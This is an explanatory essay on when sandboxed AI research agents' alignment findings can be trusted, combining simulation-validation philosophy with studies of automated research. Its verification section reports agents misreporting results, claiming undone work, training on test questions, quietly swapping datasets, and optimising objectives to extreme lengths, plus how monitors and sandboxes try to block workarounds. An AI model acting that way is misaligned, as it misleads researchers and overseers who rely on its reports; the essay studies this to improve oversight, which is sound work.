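# Can AI research agents confined to sandboxes produce trustworthy alignment findings?

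## How a sandboxed research agent works and what its findings claim

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, writes code, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. During 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used such agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. An aligned model would, for example, tell the truth under pressure and refuse to help with a crime. The agents work inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can access, and most of their experiments use models far smaller than those in public use. It is not obvious when a result from such a setting justifies a belief about the larger models.

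The problem grows with the agents' share of the work. Anthropic set out to track that share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 2026, Claude led an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out, twice its share of Anthropic's AI research as a whole.

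### A model that flatters

Suppose a research agent reports that a new training method halves sycophancy, or flattery of the user, in a model with two billion parameters. A sycophantic model might correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologise and agree when the user replies, "Are you sure? I think it is Sydney". Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and two billion is few enough that an agent can retrain the model in half an hour on one processor.

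The report is invented, but it closely resembles a real study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy. The agents tried 221 methods against sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. The paper's plot of every attempt shows that the best method closed 26% of the distance to a perfect score, so halving sycophancy would be a better result than the real agents got.

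Most of these methods are ways to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples after it has already learned from a large body of text. To find out whether the fine-tuning helped, the researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scoring may be mechanical, such as matching a letter, or another language model may grade the answers.

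A high score means little if the model or the agent has already seen the test. Researchers therefore keep a held-out test, data or tasks that they withhold from the agent and use only to check its result. One reader who commented on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about such experiments, described a simple version with three sets of images. The agent could use the first set however it liked and submit solutions for scoring on the second, which it never saw. The third set stayed out of the process altogether, and the agent's instructions said that this set was the true goal. The third set is there because an agent that submits repeatedly can use the scores to fit its method to the second set without seeing it.

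Held-out data can still closely resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution data comes from a different source or is of a different kind, which makes the test harder, though how much harder varies a good deal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. For the out-of-distribution tests, they took chat data from two collections not used in training, and harder programming problems from the same collection as the training problems. Neither set of test data is much like a conversation with a customer.

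### The working loop

In Chen and colleagues' set-up, four "librarian" agents first search the web for earlier methods relevant to a fault and write a shared survey, describing each method in enough detail for another agent to reproduce it. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then start on the same fault in parallel. Each gets a briefing that defines the behaviour to fix, names the benchmarks, gives the untrained model's score on each and lists the rules.

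The agent reads the survey and the current rankings, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its favourite as a short paper with no results in it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the same study, print one such paper on sycophancy. Its method takes questions from a public collection, lets the small model answer, and appends a stock challenge from the user. The same model then writes two continuations under different instructions, one that holds to the first answer and one that gives way. The training technique, direct preference optimization, pushes the model towards the first and away from the second by lowering this quantity:

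−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the conversation up to and including the challenge, y_w is the answer that holds firm, and y_l is the answer that concedes. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The quantity falls as the ratio of the firm answer's probability to the conceding answer's probability rises relative to the same ratio in the frozen copy.

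Before any training, one monitoring model checks the code against the rules, and another compares it with the write-up. The write-up is already locked, so the agent cannot change its reasoning to suit the result. If both models approve, the agent trains the small model for roughly 30 minutes and sends the new weights (the parameters after training) to an evaluator, a separate program outside the agent's reach. The evaluator runs the benchmarks and returns scores. It also tests general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and disqualifies a method that clearly damages any of them.

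For each benchmark the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model avoids flattery on 40% of the questions and the trained one on 70%, the method has closed (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or half, of the gap. Chen and colleagues use three to five benchmarks per fault and combine the results by the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of about 0.53 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent that does well on two benchmarks but makes no progress on the third scores zero.

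The result then appears on a shared forum with a copy of the code, and a leaderboard ranks all the methods so far. The agent starts again in a new session, with a memory file of what it has tried. It stops after 48 hours or when scores level off.

Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents much more freedom over the order of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of that study, reports that each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools to examine the model's internals or changing the weight given to different training data. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. When free to choose their own steps, they ran quick experiments to test an idea before committing to a long one.

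*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes a two-agent setup in which the forum is just a directory of files in a shared workspace. The agents cannot message each other, so one can affect the other only through the findings it posts, including what it chooses to report and how promising it makes its own line of work sound. One agent can therefore build its method on a finding from the other that nobody has checked.

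The agents in Chen and colleagues' study wrote up 1,601 methods across the ten faults. People could in principle check each one, but there are far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

### What the sandbox keeps out

The main purpose of a sandbox is safety. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which tracks research runs by another group, Arcadia Impact, says that the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported agents going to extraordinary lengths to optimise an objective. An agent that behaves this way should not have access to live systems.

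The other purpose is to keep the answers away from the agent. Wen and colleagues removed the correct training and test labels from the sandbox, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server and got back only a score. They also stored the important logs outside, in case an agent deleted them by accident. Chen and colleagues put the held-out data under a separate user account that only the evaluator can read. Their agents submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they never need to see a test question.

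Even with these restrictions, the agents in the ten-fault study can search the web and download public data, and they know the names of the benchmarks they are working on. File permissions stop an agent from opening the test file, but not from writing training examples in the style of a well-known public benchmark. The monitor is there to catch this kind of workaround. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, copies behaviour from the agent itself or another leading model, or has a larger model generate the training data. Because the monitor is a program that has to interpret these rules, how well they are enforced depends on how accurately it reads the code.

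### Four kinds of finding

The loop is built to produce findings that a method works, meaning that applying it raises a score. The flattery report contains one such finding. People tend to read more into such a report, but the additional claims need their own evidence.

One is that the benchmark's score accurately measures how much the model flatters. Running the loop a thousand times would not establish this, because the loop takes the score as given. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from designing benchmarks for a similar reason. Cotton-Barratt argues that benchmark design is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research and that, for purposes of automation, it belongs with conceptual work, which depends on theory and judgement. Chen and colleagues divide the labour similarly, with humans choosing or building the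 benchmarks and agents searching for methods.

A report may also claim to explain why its method works. The sycophancy write-up attributes models' giving way to earlier training that rewarded agreement but not holding a position. A better score is consistent with that explanation, but it would be equally consistent with the new training having only taught the model to repeat its first answer, right or wrong. Telling such explanations apart requires intervening on the supposed cause. Chen and colleagues reproduce a human researcher's proposal on deception, a related fault, that cites an experiment of this type. The experimenters copied a small model's internal activity while it answered a plain question and transplanted it into the same model under pressure. Resistance to the pressure rose from 49% to 86%. This is decent evidence that the model has the right answer available and that the pressure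 suppresses it.

No single experiment could show that a model is safe. That claim has to rest on many findings about methods, measurements and explanations, nearly all of which concern proxies for what people care about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this evidence could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

### From the report to a deployed model

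Someone who reads the flattery report and concludes that the same training would make a commercial assistant less sycophantic has made four inferences.

1. The run supports the reported result. The code did what the write-up describes, the evaluator scored the right model, and the improvement is more than luck. The benchmarks in the ten-fault study have around 200 test examples each on average. At that size a measured score of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, and an agent that keeps the best of two hundred attempts will tend to keep a lucky one.

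2. The result holds on new data and models. The trained model would also stand firm on other subjects and against other kinds of pushback, and the recipe would work on a model many times the size. For sycophancy Chen and colleagues checked with a separate benchmark in which the user keeps pressing over several turns, and with a model of four billion parameters instead of two.

3. The score measures the named property. A model that contradicted every user would never cave, and on a careless benchmark it would look like a cure for flattery. The human proposal on deception guards against the same mistake by including cases where the user's pressure points towards the truth, so that simply resisting is the wrong response.

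4. The property persists in real use. Deployed assistants hold long conversations, use tools and often go through more training after an alignment fix. In its summary of the ten-fault study Anthropic calls evaluations such as Petri, a tool that simulates hostile conversations to bring out bad behaviour, "only proxies for real-world misalignment". The company adds that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

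Any one of these inferences can fail while the others hold. A carefully run experiment, repeated on five models, may still have used a measure that counts stubbornness as honesty. The uncertainty also compounds. If a reader gives each of the four inferences an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance that the conclusion is true is at least that high, because the method might work in the commercial assistant even if one of the inferences fails, but the experiment itself can't support a higher figure.

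Some uses of a finding don't depend on all four inferences. Chen and colleagues read their comparison with human researchers as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. Someone who wants the flattery method only as a candidate for further testing mainly needs the first inference to hold, and can accept a fair amount of doubt about it because a failed method wastes only some computing time. A company that plans to release the model without further testing needs all four to hold.

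## What it means to validate a simulation, and which parts of a sandbox study are simulated

Weather forecasters and weapons designers often can't experiment on the systems they model, so they have spent decades working out when to trust a computer model's output. They usually separate verification, which is checking that the computer calculated the model's consequences correctly, from validation, which is checking that the model represents the real system well enough for its intended use. In the flattery example, verification covers the step from the run to the reported score, and validation covers every step from that score to a conclusion about a commercial assistant.

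### Verification and validation

A typical simulation begins with equations for a process such as the flow of air over a wing. Nobody can solve most such equations exactly, so programmers divide space and time into a grid and have the computer approximate the answer step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) splits verification into two tasks. Code verification checks that the program carries out the intended algorithm, without errors such as a misplaced minus sign. Solution verification checks that the algorithm's output is close to the true solution of the equations, which even flawless code can miss if the grid is too coarse. Modellers therefore run cases with a known exact answer, or make the grid finer and see whether the output stops changing much.

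The main way to validate a simulation is to compare its output with observations. Modellers often turn to simulation because observations are scarce, so they may have to settle for checking parts of the model separately. Sargent (1996), in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, a guide for practitioners, adds that a model is valid only for a stated purpose and under stated conditions, and that its builders should decide how much accuracy they need before they start, or soon after. Some of the techniques Sargent lists would be familiar to an alignment researcher. In historical data validation, modellers build the model on part of the record and test it on the rest, much like a held-out test. In an extreme-condition test, they set an input to an unlikely value and check that the result still makes sense, for example that a simulated factory with no parts in process produces nothing.

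Validation applies fully to research agents, and code verification applies easily, since the training script has to do what the write-up describes. Solution verification has only a loose counterpart, because an agent that fine-tunes a language model isn't approximating the solution to a set of equations about the world. The counterpart is checking whether the reported score is close to the average the method would get over many training runs and a much larger test.

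### Can the two be separated?

The philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks that verification and validation can't be cleanly separated. Modellers rarely use the equations they believe in most. They use a compromise that a computer can handle, and those equations have little support apart from the results they give. Sometimes modellers even choose equations whose errors cancel the errors that come from the grid, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the Arakawa operator, a device from atmospheric modelling. In such cases there is no independently credible model for the computer to solve correctly. Modellers adjust the equations and the method of calculation together, by trial and error, and test the combination against whatever facts they have.

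Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, accept this as a description of practice but still insist on separating two questions. The first is whether the computed answer is close enough to the true solution, which they regard as purely mathematical once somebody has decided what "close enough" means. The second is whether the equations represent the target system, the real system the result is meant to be about. To show that the questions are distinct, they point out that pure mathematicians also use computers but have no target system to represent.

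They also have a practical argument, which is more persuasive. If a simulation fails to match the data, the right repair depends on whether the calculation or the equations are at fault. If it does match, two errors may be cancelling each other, and they may not cancel in a case with no data. Frigg and Reiss concede that modellers often can't tell the two kinds of error apart, because they observe only the joint result. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem: when a prediction depends on several assumptions, its failure doesn't reveal which of them is wrong.

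The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Winsberg, arguing that whether an approximation is close enough to be useful is a practical question, not a mathematical one. That seems right, but Frigg and Reiss already accept that the standard depends on context, and their advice to look for the two kinds of error separately still holds.

Sandboxed agents provide support for both sides. They favour whichever combination of data, code and settings scores best, which is very close to the trial and error that Winsberg describes. Suppose the method for reducing flattery is so strong that applying it in full would make the model stubborn, but a bug in the script skips half the training examples. The two faults could cancel out, and the benchmark would show a well-balanced model. A company that rewrote the script without the bug for its own larger model would get a stubborn one. But the parts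 of an agent's experiment are much easier to test separately than those of a climate model. Anyone with the code can fix the script, leave everything else unchanged and retrain the small model in half an hour. Researchers who work in a sandbox therefore have less excuse than climate scientists for failing to separate the two kinds of error.

### Adequacy for purpose

Naomi Oreskes and colleagues warned in 1994 that calling a model "validated" breeds overconfidence. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, sees the same danger in saying that a good prediction "confirms" a model. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so there is little point in testing whether the model as a whole is true. A success in one use also gives no general licence to trust the model in others. Parker would have evaluators test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose,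 and defines adequacy in two ways:

- A model is adequate in an instance of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate in a context of use if using it on occasions of that type is very likely to achieve the purpose.

One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water will pass a danger level at certain places within 48 hours. A single correct forecast makes the model adequate in that instance, even if the forecasters were lucky. To be adequate in the context, the model must lead them to the right answer nearly every time they follow their usual procedure, with the power on and in a climate like today's.

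The definition includes the procedure and the power supply because Parker thinks a model has to suit five things jointly: a target, a user, a methodology, background circumstances and a goal. Very accurate equations may explain nothing to a reader who finds them too complicated to follow. A simplification in a forecasting model may magnify the usual errors in its starting data, but the same model might work well if people estimated the data differently.

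Representational accuracy concerns only the model and its target, so evaluators can assess it one feature at a time. They can't always assess adequacy this way, because an error in one part of a model may do no harm if another part, or a later correction, compensates for it. Evaluators may therefore be unable to say how closely each part of an adequate model should match the observations. An adequate model may also do noticeably worse after a small change in procedure, whereas an accurate one should fit good observations in any test setting.

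The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that this standard is often too demanding to be useful. Climate scientists, for example, can't show that their models will predict long-term change within a given margin of error. Katzav proposes asking only whether a model's results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet. If scientists can't show that a model is adequate even for an easier purpose, they lack evidence, and a different account of evaluation wouldn't supply it.

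Other critics might object that some science aims only at accurate description. Parker answers that accurate description can be the purpose. An excellent model can also be judged inadequate because its user is clumsy, which may seem unfair. But the judgment applies only to that use, and scientists want to know whether they will succeed with the methods they have. If they won't, it may be better to change the methods than the model.

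Another worry is that the view treats convenience as equal in importance to accuracy. Parker agrees that accurate models are often desirable, but argues that impractical models can stop scientists from achieving their purpose just as effectively as inaccurate ones. For instance, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues wanted to compare many water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century, within a five-year programme. A model too slow to run them all would have been no use to them, however accurate it was.

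Under Parker's scheme, whether a research agent's testbed (the models, data, scenarios and scoring behind a finding) is adequate depends on how the finding will be used. Suppose a company's safety team tries the three best flattery methods from the leaderboard on its commercial assistant and needs at least one to work. The two-billion-parameter testbed could exaggerate every gain and still be adequate, as long as good methods tend to finish near the top. If the team instead deploys the winning method without another test, the testbed has to get the size of the effect roughly right and show any side effects, and it may well be inadequate for that. Another team might want to know only whether a certain fault is possible in a language model, and one clear case in a small model would answer that question.

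One way to find out whether a model is adequate is to look at how it is built, which is sometimes enough to rule it out. Parker gives the example of a climate model whose ocean has no internal movement. Such a model can't show how ocean movement will change. By the same reasoning, a benchmark in which the user objects once can't detect flattery that builds up over fifty messages.

A direct test examines a sample of real uses. The safety team could collect methods already tried on both small and large models, and count how often the small model's top three included one that worked on the large model. Where a direct test is impossible, evaluators must use similar cases and judge how much the differences matter. Parker describes scientists who can't wait for a nuclear accident to test their model of how radioactive material would spread. They can check it against the spread of other materials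 elsewhere, but if the land there is flatter, success is only weak evidence that the model would be accurate for a nuclear accident.

### Are simulations experiments?

People tend to trust experiments more than simulations, and much of a sandbox study looks like a laboratory experiment. Philosophers disagree about whether calling a study an experiment should make it more credible. Steve Norton and Frederick Suppe argue that simulations can justify belief because they literally are experiments. In their account, a running program can detect facts about the world as an instrument does, provided that strict formal relations hold between the physical system, the model and the computer. But an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that very few real simulations are likely to meet these conditions, because nearly all of them simplify and approximate too much.

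Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch sharply distinguish experiments from simulations. A chemist controls the chemicals of interest, they say, whereas someone running a simulation controls only a model of the phenomenon. But experimenters often work with stand-ins too. Mendel grew peas to learn about heredity in general, and biologists study worms and fruit flies for similar reasons. Isabelle Peschard defends the distinction by separating what an experiment is about from what motivates it. Biologists who experiment on a worm learn first about the worm, whatever larger question they have in mind, whereas a simulation of a storm is about the storm rather than the computer running it.

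Francesco Guala distinguishes experiments from simulations by how they resemble their targets. An experimental object is made of the same material as its target, while a simulation resembles its target only in form. Mary Morgan concludes from this that experiments support stronger inferences. She also holds that simulations can't surprise researchers the way experiments can.

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, rejects both of Morgan's claims as general rules. Parke points out that simulations can surprise researchers, who can't foresee everything their code implies and often didn't write all of it. Adrian Currie defends Morgan by arguing that experiments offer a special kind of surprise, which comes from bringing theory into contact with the world.

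In discussing the strength of inferences, Parke describes an experiment that Richard Lenski's group began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one cell. After 10,000 generations, three of the populations were mutating about a hundred times faster than before. Researchers inferred that the same mechanism might raise mutation rates in disease-causing bacteria outside the laboratory. They also noticed that cell size had increased in sudden steps, and suggested that a similar process might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. Both inferences are based on the same experiment, but the one about fossils is a much larger extrapolation. Knowing that the work was an experiment doesn't help anyone judge how far to trust either.

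An experiment can also mislead when it uses the same material as the system it is meant to represent. A wind tunnel contains real air, but Frigg and Reiss note that its walls cause turbulence that can distort the results. They also quote the philosopher Max Black, who observed that a model of a uranium bomb won't explode if it is too small. A good simulation of the solar system shares no material with the planets, yet it represents their orbits better than any experiment could.

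Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, treats simulation studies as material experiments "in a straightforward sense", since a computer running a program is a physical object. Conclusions about the target depend on whether that object resembles it in the relevant respects. This position is the most useful one here because it makes the label matter less. Whatever researchers call their study, they need an argument for external validity, meaning that what they learned about the object they studied also holds for the system they care about.

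### Sorting the parts of a sandbox study

What that argument has to show depends on the object, and a single sandbox study can contain several kinds.

The small model in the flattery study, Qwen3.5-2B, is a real language model rather than a simulation of one, so a well-run experiment shows directly what the training did to it. In Peschard's terms, the experiment is about the small model, and the commercial assistant is the motivation. Extending the result to the assistant requires arguing that the two share the mechanism that produces the effect, as when results from mice are extended to people. There is some reason to think they do, since both learned to predict text and both may have picked up flattery from training that rewarded agreement. But some behaviour may appear only above a certain size, as with Black's bomb, and Chen and colleagues' check used a model of four billion parameters,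 which is only a little further up the scale.

When a user in a sandbox study asks "Are you sure?", the words come from a script or another language model, so the user is simulated even though the model that answers is real. A fictional company with invented staff and emails, in which researchers watch whether an AI agent leaks a document, is also simulated. For these simulated parts, researchers have to show that the imitation behaves like the original in whatever ways affect the model's response. A user's persistence might affect the response a great deal, for example, while spelling mistakes may have no effect.

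One technique on Sargent's list, the Turing test, would suit this problem. In this test, people who know the real system try to tell its output from the simulation's. For example, experienced customer-service staff could try to pick out the artificial complaints from a mix of real and artificial ones. Researchers could also count how often real users give up after one objection and how often they come back with false evidence, then compare those rates with the simulated users' rates.

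Sometimes researchers have no existing system to compare a simulation with, such as when it depicts a future company run largely by AI agents. Giuseppe Primiero argues that simulations of artificial systems need their own kind of validation, in which researchers compare the simulation with the system they intend rather than one that exists. That may be the best anyone can do, but two researchers who imagine the future company differently will disagree about whether the simulation is valid, and no observation available today can settle their disagreement.

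A weak model that stands in for a human supervisor is an analogy. Wen and colleagues had a weaker model supervise a stronger one because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In both cases, the supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. But the weak model doesn't simulate a person, because nobody built it to reproduce human mistakes.

Such an analogy can work if the relation is what produces the result. Frigg and Reiss describe research on the human ankle, whose stability depends on the geometry of the joint and hardly at all on what the bones are made of. A simple mechanical model therefore gave predictions that clinical data confirmed. Similarly, a weak model may be able to stand in for human supervisors if the gap in ability determines which training methods succeed, but it may not if the kind of mistake also matters. People share certain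 biases, for example, and a strong model could learn to predict these and tell its supervisors what they want to hear. If a weak model's errors were more scattered, the strong model would have less of a pattern to exploit. Researchers could check by having people supervise some of the same tasks and seeing whether the same methods still work best.

Strong evidence about one part of a study doesn't validate the other parts. An agent that retrains the small model a hundred times against the same scripted user will learn precisely how that model responds to the script, but not whether real users talk like the script.

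### When a sandbox is enough

Mathematical proofs are an exception to nearly all of this, because mathematicians can write them in Lean, a formal language that spells out every step so that a computer can check it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results from November 2026 that rely on Lean. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy use of AI, proved that the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid, can "blow up" in finite time with no outside force. Roughly, this means that the solution stops being smooth and some quantity in it grows without limit. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which has far-reaching consequences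 for the distribution of prime numbers.

Tao ranks the results by how well mathematicians understand them so far. The Euler proof has a readable paper, while the Navier–Stokes paper still needs to be written up properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis exists only as an enormous body of Lean code, from which people are trying to extract the strategy. Lean can check a proof that nobody understands, so these differences don't affect whether the theorems are true.

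An AI agent could produce such a proof in a sealed sandbox. The checker rejects every attempt that contains a mistake, so the agent's motives don't matter, and keeping the best of a million attempts does no harm, although it would badly inflate a benchmark score.

The Navier–Stokes proof includes a simulation. According to Tao, its strategy is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that it can be converted into an exact one. This is a complete solution verification, whereas an engineer would refine the grid and look for signs of convergence. The theorem is about the equations, so it needs no validation. Using it to predict infinite speeds in a water pipe would require validation, because the equations treat water as continuous and real water consists of molecules.

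Someone has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. If the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes statement left out the condition that the flow starts smooth, an agent could start with a flow that had already broken down and "prove" the result at once. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to evaluate written proofs piece by piece, identifies two ways the translation can go wrong. The Lean statement may misstate the original claim, or it may concern a different step from the one in the written argument.

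In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof of a Navier–Stokes blow-up doesn't correspond to the written version. Quanta Magazine covered the proof in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Hansen also argues that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is in general harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop.

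This is a good reason not to treat a Lean file as a certificate for the accompanying text. But a theorem can still be true when two versions of its proof don't match. Its truth depends on whether the final formal statement is faithful, and to check that, people need to read only the statement and the definitions it relies on, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

Alignment claims seldom come with a statement that experts could check in this way. For example, none of the terms in "This assistant does not flatter its users" is exactly defined. Someone could define flattery as giving up a correct answer after an objection, and might then prove that a small network never does this on a limited set of inputs. But the definition would leave out gushing praise for a bad poem, and the proof wouldn't cover most of what people type. A high score on a flattery benchmark therefore doesn't establish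 that an agent's model avoids flattery, whereas a proof that Lean accepts does establish the theorem.

Even a perfect definition would leave questions of fact unanswered, such as how real users behave and what later training will do to the model. Some alignment research consists of theorems, for instance about when a weak judge can find the truth by listening to two stronger systems argue. A sandbox is enough for proving such a theorem, but people have to study a deployed system to find out whether it meets the theorem's assumptions.

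## Verification: whether the run supports the result the agent reports

No program checks an agent's experiment as thoroughly as Lean checks a proof. Someone has to establish that the flattery method worked on the small model before asking whether it would work on a commercial assistant. The training script may contain a bug. The training data may include test questions, so that the model scores well from memory. The write-up may describe a method that the code doesn't carry out, or quote a number from a different run. Even an agent that avoids all these mistakes may have tried two hundred methods and reported the one that scored best by chance.

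### How often agents misreport their work

The best measurements come from outside alignment research. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine AI agents each attempted every follow-up, producing 135 papers in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compared each paper with its code and logs, and failed 114 of them on integrity. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the logs, in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't, and in 23 the agent had used held-out data during development. Many papers had more than one fault.

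A paper failed if it broke a single condition. Six of the nine agents never passed, while GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, passed on 11 of its 15 papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested the judging by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude also ranked OpenAI's agents first, but it passed 12 of the 30 papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The ranking of the agents therefore looks more reliable than the overall failure rate.

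Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found 53 results without proper support. Six had no source in the agent's files, and the other 47 were real values taken from the wrong place. For example, a standard deviation was reported as a mean, and a single training run's result was reported as the average of three. Such errors are hard to catch automatically. A program that only searched the files for each reported number accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones.

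Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, reran the code behind papers that five AI research systems had written about computer-systems problems. For the two worst systems, the reported score reproduced in only 5 of 12 papers. For the researchers' own system, it reproduced in all 12, though they had also designed the audit. A paper can report a wrong number without anyone inventing it. In one failure, the final code scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of a variant that the system had built to test one component. The model that wrote the paper had received scores from every stage of the search, and it used one that was better than the final code's.

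Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, deliberately mislabeled part of a dataset and gave it to two systems. With 20% of the test labels flipped, even a perfect method should score only about 80%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in two runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it made itself, and it sometimes didn't mention the change in its papers. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it had looked at the test answers.

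*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which 5 of 12 experiments failed to run and 4 of 7 manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. In contrast, reviewers for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) read all the code and model calls behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results, although 7 of the 11 people surveyed had expected cherry-picking. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents misreport, but they show that misreporting isn't inevitable.

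These rates don't carry over directly to alignment sandboxes. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the evaluator computes each score, so an agent can't raise its place on the leaderboard by misquoting a number. But its code can still differ from its description, and a reader who sees only the write-up can't tell.

An agent may also train its model on the test. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined 119 existing runs, most of them from PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours to fine-tune a small language model. The benchmark's auditors had found cheating in 11 of the 90 runs they ruled on. Agents running on two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, nearly always cheated in the same way. They looked up which test questions the trained model had failed, wrote training examples to cover them, and tested again. Chen and colleagues' agents can't do this directly, because only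 the evaluator can read the held-out questions.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two leading agents working in the same loop. One memorised the data that produced its score in all its runs, while the other always kept its solutions general, even when this lowered its score. A leaderboard that shows only the score favours the agent that memorises.

### The luckiest of many scores

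Selection is harder to spot than a bug, because every step of the run can be correct. Suppose an agent tries 150 methods and none of them does anything, so every trained model has a true accuracy of 50%. The evaluator scores each model on 200 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true accuracy, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the highest of 150 scores lies on average about 2.65 standard errors above the truth. That is about 9 points, so the leaderboard would typically show a winner at around 59%. On Chen and colleagues' scale, this useless method would appear to close almost a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

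This upward bias, which comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores, is called the selection effect. It grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 5 points for ten methods to 11 for a thousand. Averaging four independent benchmarks of 200 questions each halves the standard error and therefore the bias, to a little under 5 points. Scoring the winner once on 200 new questions removes the bias, because the luck that put it on top doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 50%.

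The real bias may be smaller, because all 150 methods are tested on the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score without favoring any one method. If the methods share half the variance of their errors, the bias falls to between 6 and 7 points.

It may also be larger if the agent fits its methods to the scores as they come in. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and the researchers withheld those of a seventh. Over 34 candidate methods, the prediction error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01 on the six models but rose from 3.90 to 4.00 on the seventh.

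Usually some of the methods do work. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top score will then be about 61% on average, but the method that earned it will have a true accuracy of only 52% or 53%. Choosing that method is better than choosing at random, though about three-quarters of its apparent gain is luck and a lower-ranked method is probably better. The ranking is still useful to a safety team that only wants candidates for further testing, but a company that quotes the 11-point gain will mislead people.

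Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured the effect in systems that rewrite an AI agent's prompts or written instructions to improve it, keeping a change if the score goes up. Over 16 runs, the recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the system and model. The researchers then scored every version again, eight times per task instead of once, and found changes ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. In a separate test on 100 sets of instructions, picking the one with the higher score identified the better one only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

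Those agents work on long computer tasks, where outcomes vary a lot between attempts, and their weights never change. Short questions put to a fine-tuned model may well produce less noise. But the result shows that a score can rise throughout a run even when what it measures doesn't change.

Noise can also send later research in the wrong direction. Some of the records that Shi and colleagues studied came from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In those records, only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed really beat the run's best result so far, and 60% of the follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. On a set of chip-design tasks, 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

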